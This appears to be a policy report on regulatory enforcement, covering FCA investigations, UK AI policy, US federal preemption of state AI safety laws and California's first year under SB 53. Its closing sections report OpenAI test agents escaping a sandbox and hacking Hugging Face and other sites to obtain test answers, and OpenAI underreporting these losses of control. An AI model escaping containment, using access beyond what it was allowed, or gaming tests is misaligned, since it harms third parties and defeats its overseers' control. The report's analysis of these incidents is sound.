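### Has the FCA become less willing to enforce?

The number of open investigations has fallen sharply since 2023. The table combines figures from HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement* and FCA's *Enforcement data*.

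| FCA investigations, year to 31 March | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 25 | 23 | 33 |
| Closed | 60 | 81 | 36 |
| Still open at year end | 188 | 130 | 127 |

These numbers imply that about 223 investigations were open in March 2023, five months before the objective took effect. The total has since fallen by 43%, almost entirely from closing old cases in the first two years. The number of new cases barely changed and then rose.

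The FCA says it "purposefully streamlined" its portfolio to work faster and deter more. It closed around 100 investigations without action after 2023 to clear old cases and concentrate on fewer, more important ones, according to Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond*. A lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *FCA's enforcement focuses on financial crime* said the FCA had stopped using investigations as a "diagnostic tool", meaning a way to find out whether anything was wrong. This explanation is plausible, since an investigation that drags on for five years is hard on the people involved and ties up staff. But outsiders can't tell how many of the abandoned cases were weak rather than merely difficult.

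Fines show no clear break in 2023. The FCA's published totals for calendar years were about £568 million in 2021, £216 million in 2022 and £53 million in 2023. Much of the decline therefore came before the competitiveness objective returned in 2023, although almost half of the 2021 total was a single criminal fine on the bank NatWest. Fines then recovered to £186 million in the year to March 2025 and fell to £129 million in the following year.

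The mix of cases matters more than the total. Over three quarters of the FCA's enforcement work concerns financial crime, and hardly anyone argues that London must tolerate fraud to stay competitive. Pressure would be more likely to affect cases against established firms under broad standards such as the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Around mid-2025, the City of London Corporation noted that the FCA had brought no major case under the duty. But in the year to March 2026, the FCA opened 12 investigations in the category that includes it, up from two the year before.

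That increase came just after ministers had pressed regulators hardest, which suggests that pressure doesn't stop the FCA from opening cases. It doesn't show whether the FCA will finish them. Most of the political backlash comes once a case is public, so the outcomes of these 12 cases will be better evidence of the effect of pressure than their number.

### The AI bill

Britain has no publish-and-follow law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. Two months later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business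 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain plans to seek agreement on those principles when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

One good reason to put international rules first is that if every country adopts the same requirement, no company can escape it by moving, and much of the competitiveness argument disappears. British financial regulation already works partly this way, because the growth objective requires regulators to align with international standards. But those standards existed before Parliament wrote the objective, whereas governments have yet to agree on the AI principles. A country that benefits from delay can also hold up the negotiations. Until Parliament passes a law, no British regulator can punish an AI company simply for breaking its own safety framework.

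## The race argument and the threat of federal preemption in the United States

American opponents of state AI laws usually warn of losing a race with China. President Trump used a race to justify his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and asserts that, to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It focuses on state laws because Congress has passed no general AI law, while the states have passed many. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count reported by S&P Global.

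### The case for one national rule

The race argument is most persuasive as a point about national security. The most capable models can find flaws in software and speed up military research, so the country whose companies lead gains a military advantage as well as an economic one. If that country is China, its government also gains more influence over the technical standards that other countries adopt. A lead can also help safety, because a company that is well ahead can spend a month fixing a dangerous model without falling behind. But the lead may be small, and several minor delays could erase it.

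Differing state rules could cause such delays. A company operating nationwide has to check and reconcile each state's definitions, deadlines and reporting requirements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made this argument in an August 2025 letter to California's governor titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their American rivals faced inconsistent standards. He asked the governor to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry.

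State politicians also have little reason to consider the full harm of a delay, because they get the credit for acting on safety while the whole country suffers if it loses its lead in AI.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written the leading bills for a national law. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". If a model helped someone attack the electricity grid, the victims could live anywhere. This is a good reason to set the rules nationally, but it supports strict rules as much as lenient ones.

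### Whether following a framework slows a developer

California Attorney General Rob Bonta denies that a state has to choose between safety and leadership. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), he said states can "both nurture evolving innovation and protect our residents". He pointed out that California has the world's fourth largest economy. That shows the state has prospered despite its regulations, but not that a strict AI law would leave its economy unharmed.

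In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that state legislatures have protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The inconvenience of differing state rules matters less if the alternative is no rules.

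The complaint about differing rules is also weaker for publish-and-follow laws than for AI laws in general. Trump's order stresses the burden on start-ups, but these laws require a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The three states' definitions are nearly the same, so a company could write one framework for all of them. Some differences remain, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents and Illinois's yearly audit. A company could meet all the deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, the shortest of them, although a rushed report may be less accurate.

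How much the duty to follow a framework slows a company depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a developer has promised to have an outside laboratory test a model's safeguards before release, and the test takes a month. The law adds only some paperwork if the developer would have run the test anyway, but it delays the model by a month if the developer would have skipped the test to match a rival's launch. The law's main purpose is to stop companies from abandoning their promises under competitive pressure, so its supporters can't also claim that it never slows anyone.

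However, most of the delay comes from the company's own choices, since it decides what to promise. The law can therefore hurt a careful company more than a careless one, because a rival that promised less can launch sooner. The race argument gives companies a reason to promise less.

How much a month's delay would matter depends on the size of the American lead over China. Neither Trump's order nor Lehane's letter includes an estimate of that lead or of how long any state law delays a model. The claim that requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks endangers the lead is therefore an inference from general principles about regulation.

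Some parts of a safety framework may protect the United States' lead in AI. Each framework must cover the security of the model's weights, and a foreign government that steals the weights gets the model without training it. Enforcing a company's security commitments therefore helps the United States stay ahead. The race argument is a stronger objection to slow testing before release than to rules against theft.

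### OpenAI's request to California

California's legislature was still debating SB 53 when Lehane sent his letter. He recommended that the state treat a developer as compliant once it signed a similar framework elsewhere, like the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for dangers to national security. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code, and it had already agreed to work with CAISI.

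There is a reasonable case for this. A federal agency can use secret information and security experts that a state lacks, so a second, weaker state review might add little. Lehane also wrote that the EU code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, a California law would duplicate them, but it would cost OpenAI little to obey.

But read literally, Lehane's proposal would have let a developer satisfy California's law by signing the code, even if it later broke its promises. Bonta could not then have sued over a broken framework, however strong his evidence. He would have had to rely on the European Commission or on CAISI, whose agreements with companies are voluntary.

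California adopted only a narrow version of the idea. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's rules on incident reports. A developer that chooses this option violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. It is unclear whether Lehane's letter influenced the clause.

In the letter, Lehane also warned against a liability regime for smaller developers that "pushes them out of California". He said the state should avoid creating an AI version of its Environmental Quality Act, a law that critics blame for long delays to building projects.

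### The promise to stay

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI had begun as a charity and wanted to turn its business arm into a more conventional company. It needed the cooperation of Attorney General Bonta, whose office supervises charitable assets in California.

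Bonta reached an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 and allowed its restructuring. He praised the agreement for protecting charitable assets, prioritizing safety and keeping OpenAI in California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that day that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

The agreement is good evidence that an elected enforcer can treat a company's location as a public benefit worth bargaining for. In the enforcement model, this lowers B, the value of winning a case, if the case might drive the company away. But nobody has shown that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in return for the promise to stay. The promise may also have made later enforcement easier, because a company that has publicly promised to stay can't threaten to leave as convincingly. Bonta sued OpenAI a year later (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden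 State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

A developer that moved from California to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still have to obey SB 53, because the law defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue, not by where they are headquartered. California, however, would lose jobs and tax revenue.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry also used super PACs to try to influence who would write the rules. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

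The industry was divided. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic.

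Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million on his side, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

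A state legislator might conclude from this race that writing an AI safety law attracts millions of dollars in attack ads. The race is weaker evidence that voters punish candidates for supporting such laws, since the winner also supported AI safety.

Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election that November. Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. The largest sum went to South Carolina's Senate race, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency spending together and found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive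 races with results by 4 November.

These defeats are easy to overinterpret. Most of the money in White's count came from cryptocurrency companies. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of the Republicans the industries supported might have lost anyway.

Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. This is clearer evidence of public opposition, but those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, land or jobs, and may not want a lawsuit over a safety framework.

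The defeats still weaken one possible source of pressure. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that they now fear it less. The same may be true of AI companies. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

This spending mostly targeted Congress, so it could affect state enforcers only indirectly, through a federal law that took away their powers. Voters re-elected Bonta, who had 63.6% of the vote on election night, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). Law360 noted that his Republican opponent had briefly worked in Trump's Justice Department. Bonta's lead suggests that federal disapproval is unlikely to make a Democratic attorney general lose an election in California,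 though it doesn't show what voters thought of his AI policy.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

Supporters of federal preemption have tried several methods since 2025.

| Date | Attempt | What it meant for state AI laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | States could not enforce most AI laws, for ten years in the first version | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
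| Late 2025 | Provision in the annual defence bill | Federal law would override state laws on AI risks | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits against states and conditions on federal money | In force, but state laws remain valid |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft bill | No state laws on developing AI models for three years | Sponsors revised it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | In committee |
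| November 2026 | Trahan's proposed revision | Stronger state laws would survive | Under discussion |

The first and broadest attempt at federal preemption would have restricted states from enforcing rules that limited or regulated AI models and systems, while allowing laws that made AI easier to use. Its supporters shortened the ban from ten years to five as a compromise before the Senate rejected it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Members of both parties objected. Republican governors were among those worried about child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer.

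That autumn, supporters tried and again failed to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year and is reluctant to delay. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

Trump's executive order, signed on 11 December 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways to override state laws using their existing powers.

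In its list, the Commerce Department had to identify laws that may force developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That description could closely fit publish-and-follow laws, because publishing a framework and reporting an incident are both disclosures. JD Supra's *March 2026* named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that the review might cover. According to S&P Global, two members of Congress also asked for action against the RAISE Act, arguing that it made New York a "de facto national regulator".

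### What the order can do without Congress

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the president can't create that federal law alone; it has to come from Congress, a treaty or an agency using powers Congress gave it. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes preemption, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). SB 53 still took effect in January 2026, the month after Trump signed the order, and Bonta could enforce it from then on.

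The order directs federal officials to use powers they already have. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but a judge has to agree. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the task force may use any legal argument it can find. A First Amendment challenge to a publish-and-follow law would have some basis. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. A safety framework differs from those reports because it describes the company's own precautions against physical harm, and a court might well allow the state to require it.

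The administration can also withhold some money from states. The order makes states with "onerous" laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for part of a $42 billion programme that extends high-speed internet. The restriction covers only the money left after a state has paid to build its network, about $21 billion nationwide, according to JD Supra. News From The States reported that the federal government had yet to release $293 million to New Mexico, 43% of the state's total. The state wanted the money to train workers and connect schools and libraries. The order relies on legal provisions about approving and using these funds, according to Lawfare, and a state could argue in court that those provisions don't let the Commerce Department punish it for an unrelated AI law.

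Another clause requires federal agencies to consider whether they can make other grants conditional on a state's "binding agreement" not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. If a state signed, its law would remain in force and companies would still have a legal duty to publish and follow their frameworks, but for several years nobody could penalise them for breaking it. This may be the clearest case of competitiveness pressure on an enforcer in American AI policy, because the federal government would in effect pay the state not to enforce its law.

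Making federal grants conditional on a promise not to enforce SB 53 would be difficult in California. The governor's agencies apply for most federal grants, but the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and doesn't answer to the governor. A federal agency would also need the Attorney General's agreement, or a court willing to hold the Attorney General to a promise made by another state agency. The people who lost the money would still complain, and might complain to the Attorney General.

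The other agencies face similar limits. In December 2025, Bonta and other attorneys general wrote to the FCC that it had no authority over information services such as AI, so it could not override state laws about them. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which its law against deceptive practices could displace state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. Butler and Bonta both have a stake in the outcome, but by the end of November no court had accepted the FTC's theory.

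### What happened in Colorado

Colorado is the best test of whether federal pressure changes state law. In 2024 the state passed a law to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Trump criticised it by name in his order, claiming it might force models to give false answers. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Addicting Info, this was the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. The department argued that companies would have to consider race, sex and religion to prevent unequal results, which would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

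Colorado gave in before any court ruled. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. Until the end of 2029, the law also gives companies a chance to correct violations before facing a penalty.

Polis signed the new law about a month after the lawsuit, which suggests that the lawsuit helped bring it about. But businesses had attacked the original law since 2024 and the state had already delayed it, so Colorado might have weakened it without any federal threat. The case also concerns legislators, who can rewrite a law, whereas an attorney general has to decide whether to enforce the law as it stands.

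The federal government has continued to oppose other kinds of state AI law. The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 still used Colorado's original law as an example two months after Colorado repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). In August, the Justice Department supported another xAI lawsuit, this one against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people (*Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, Raw Story, 2026).

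Other states still adopted publish-and-follow laws. New York completed the RAISE Act three months after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its own law later in 2026.

### The House bills

Obernolte and Trahan's bills are a more serious threat to state publish-and-follow laws than the order, because Congress can override those laws. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, contained the three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 the most. General laws and rules on the use of AI would have survived.

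The draft would have replaced these laws with similar federal duties. Large developers would still have had to publish frameworks and hire a licensed outside organisation to check them every six months. A background document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also listed a California law on training data among those the draft would override. That law applies even to small developers.

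Safety groups objected more to the preemption clause than to the new duties. Carson argued that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted a similar law with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

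Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four co-sponsors, two from each party. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reports and openness about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

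In some ways the FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53. It would allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that broke its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. Under SB 53, a court that counted the whole period as one violation could impose at most $1 million. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

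State attorneys general who opted in would receive audit reports and could enforce the federal duties themselves. Preemption of this kind would give Bonta a different law to enforce, possibly with better evidence and heavier fines, so a preemption bill would not necessarily weaken enforcement.

The FRONTIER Act has two weaknesses for enforcement, though. The Commerce Department, which promotes American business, would write the detailed rules and license the auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also points out that the bill gives employees no way to report violations. Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a company broke its framework.

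On 19 November 2026, after the election, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. This answers Carson's objection, but courts would have to decide how to treat a state law that is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. SB 53, for example, protects employees who report violations, but its fines are lower than the FRONTIER Act's. A company sued under such a law could argue that the law was weaker overall and therefore no longer applied, which would reduce the state's chance of winning.

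### How a threat could deter without becoming law

Congress had overridden none of these state laws by early December 2026. The threat of preemption might still affect enforcers, because an office has to invest in enforcement before it can use a law. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an attorney general could spend $3 million on experts who understand AI safety testing. If their work on publish-and-follow cases would be worth $1.5 million a year for five years, or $7.5 million, the office should hire them.

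Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Congress will override the law after one year. The experts would be worth $1.5 million in the first year and have a 20% chance of producing the other $6 million, for an expected value of $2.7 million. The office would no longer hire them. If Congress then failed to act, the state would have a valid law and nobody able to enforce it. At a 50% chance of preemption, the expected value would be $4.5 million and the office would still hire them, so the threat of preemption prevents hiring only if it is credible.

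The type of preemption matters too. A moratorium would make the experts much less useful, but under the FRONTIER Act they could do almost the same work, so the prospect of that bill should deter an office much less than the prospect of a moratorium. Some of their skills would also be useful in other cases against AI companies.

An attorney general who fears preemption has a reason to sue under general consumer protection law instead of an AI safety framework law. Neither House bill would preempt general consumer protection laws, and courts have interpreted them for decades. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. They alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Bonta's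 suit against OpenAI a month later also relied on general laws.

These lawsuits fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. California had the only publish-and-follow law in force at the time, so attorneys general in other states could not have sued under one. General laws also cover harms such as a chatbot's effect on a child, which fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. No public document shows an attorney general choosing a general law out of fear of preemption, or deciding not to hire experts for that reason.

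### The White House accord and the attorneys general

The federal government's position became more complicated in September 2026, when Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Justice Department also created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

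The president has asked the leading companies for auditors, which makes it harder to argue that any safety duty would cause the United States to lose the race. The accord could help states enforce their laws, because an auditor might find a broken promise that no official would have noticed. But it could also revive Lehane's argument that a company with a federal agreement should not have to satisfy a state as well. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a state that accepted this argument would replace a legal duty with a commitment that a company can abandon.

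Attorneys general have shown no public sign of giving way. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The 36 who opposed preemption in 2025 included the attorneys general of Utah, Louisiana, South Carolina and other Republican states. Those from Republican states took a greater political risk than Bonta did in opposing the president's policy.

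But suing an AI company over a safety framework takes far more of an office's resources than signing a letter. When Bonta announced the 2025 letter, he named scams that use faked voices and images, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and sexual conversations with children. These harms have identifiable victims, and states can already sue over them under general consumer law. The letters are good evidence that attorneys general want to keep their power over AI, but weaker evidence that they will use it when a company breaks a promise about catastrophic risk and nobody has yet been hurt.

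## What California's attorney general did in the first year of SB 53

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, which means it might help someone do serious damage by hacking. The Midas Project said the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

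Attorney General Rob Bonta took no public action over that complaint. But in November 2026 he sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53, after its AI agents attacked another company. California is home to many of the leading AI developers and has the most to lose if they leave, so these two cases are a good first test of how willing the state is to enforce the law against them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

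The safeguards in dispute are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI said it needed them only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but it was confident that it had complied because its tests and internal safety advisers had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

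The Midas Project doubted the tests because OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, and because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks alone. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release if it was unclear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

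An enforcer would therefore have to prove both what the clause meant and what the model could do. A court might read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But courts also hesitate to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI's good faith would not excuse it for departing from its framework.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had announced no action over the release. Political pressure could explain this, but so could the weakness of the case. The release had no known victims, the meaning of the clause was in doubt, and the penalty for a single violation was capped at $1 million. In the enforcement model, q and B were both low, so even an office under no pressure might have declined to sue. The office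 may also have investigated privately and concluded that OpenAI was right.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models were running AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

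About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the test answers. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had reached other customers' models or applications. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

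### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in early September and said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarising a Politico report). On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, and his office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's business arm.

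The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while testing models it knew to be dangerous, despite having assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control. The office also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped.

Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the state lists intrusions at RubyGems, a library of shared software, at the Wikimedia Foundation and on Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In another case, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its own passwords and keys.

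According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI otherwise answered the office's subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The office sued 47 days after it served the September subpoena. The dispute over documents may partly explain the speed, because a lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand them over. By contrast, after HBOS failed, the team at Britain's FSA that investigated Peter Cummings wanted a reasonable prospect of success before it opened an investigation. Bonta went to court without much of the evidence he had demanded, which shows more appetite for enforcement than the FSA had but also carries a greater risk of losing. No court has yet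 ruled on the state's allegations.

### What the state has to prove

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The opening pages don't mention SB 53 either, and neither do the news reports by Xinhua, Boone and Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can prove one by showing that the company broke another law, even one the caption doesn't list. The state accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the offence that SB 53 created. But a company's internal policies may differ from its published framework, and SB 53 makes only the published framework binding.

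| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The company departed from its published framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The company used an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | The company unreasonably interfered with rights that a community shares |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation by each defendant, plus restitution | No fixed penalty |
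| Court orders | None for a broken framework | An order to stop or change the practice | An order to end the nuisance |

A case about misleading statements is easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. The state has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer relied on them. Under SB 53 it would also have to show that the assurances concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that it was talking about ordinary cybersecurity, and that five stolen datasets fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

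The public nuisance claim is less certain. People have long used nuisance law against harms such as pollution, where one party's conduct affects a whole neighbourhood. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. A judge will have to decide whether that danger is definite enough to count as a public nuisance.

The older law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. If a court found that each defendant had misled a million ChatGPT users, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state would first have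 to win, and a judge could then set a much lower penalty.

### Why the state relied on older laws

A gap in SB 53 is the best-supported explanation. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was injured. The law also has a category for models that deceive their developers, but it covers only deception outside of testing (Regulatory Oversight, 2025, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*), and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

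Other parts of SB 53 don't have this gap. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, not just from releasing it. A framework must also address the risks of using models inside the company. If OpenAI's framework had promised specific controls on internal tests, breaking that promise could have violated SB 53 even though the attack itself was not reportable. But the state would have had to find a promise that was precise enough. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules because of the escapes, which suggests that the old rules did not deal with them well.

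The gap may itself result from competitiveness pressure. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, earlier wrote the stricter SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that AI companies would leave the state. Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill, and that Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. The legislature then narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident before passing the bill. Pressure on legislators can therefore prevent a case years before an enforcer would have to decide whether to bring it.

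The older laws also allow stronger court orders. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to secure its test environments might delay OpenAI's next model, which would matter far more to the company than a $1 million penalty. If the aim was to make OpenAI safer, the older laws were more useful, even if the state could have proved a violation of SB 53.

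Legal risk may also have discouraged Bonta from bringing the first SB 53 case. The leading preemption bills in Congress would leave general consumer protection law in place, and a new law is easier to challenge in court. In December 2025, xAI sued Bonta to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data, days before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). OpenAI could have responded to an SB 53 case by challenging SB 53 itself, though this would have been awkward because it had just asked California to make the law stricter.

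Bonta also seems to have preferred the older laws before the threats to the newer ones became serious. In 2025, before SB 53 existed, his office told AI companies in two legal advisories that existing California laws applied to them. When Bonta announced his investigation of OpenAI, he said he was watching whether the industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. His lawyers have used such laws for years, so habit and experience may explain the choice just as well as fear of preemption does.

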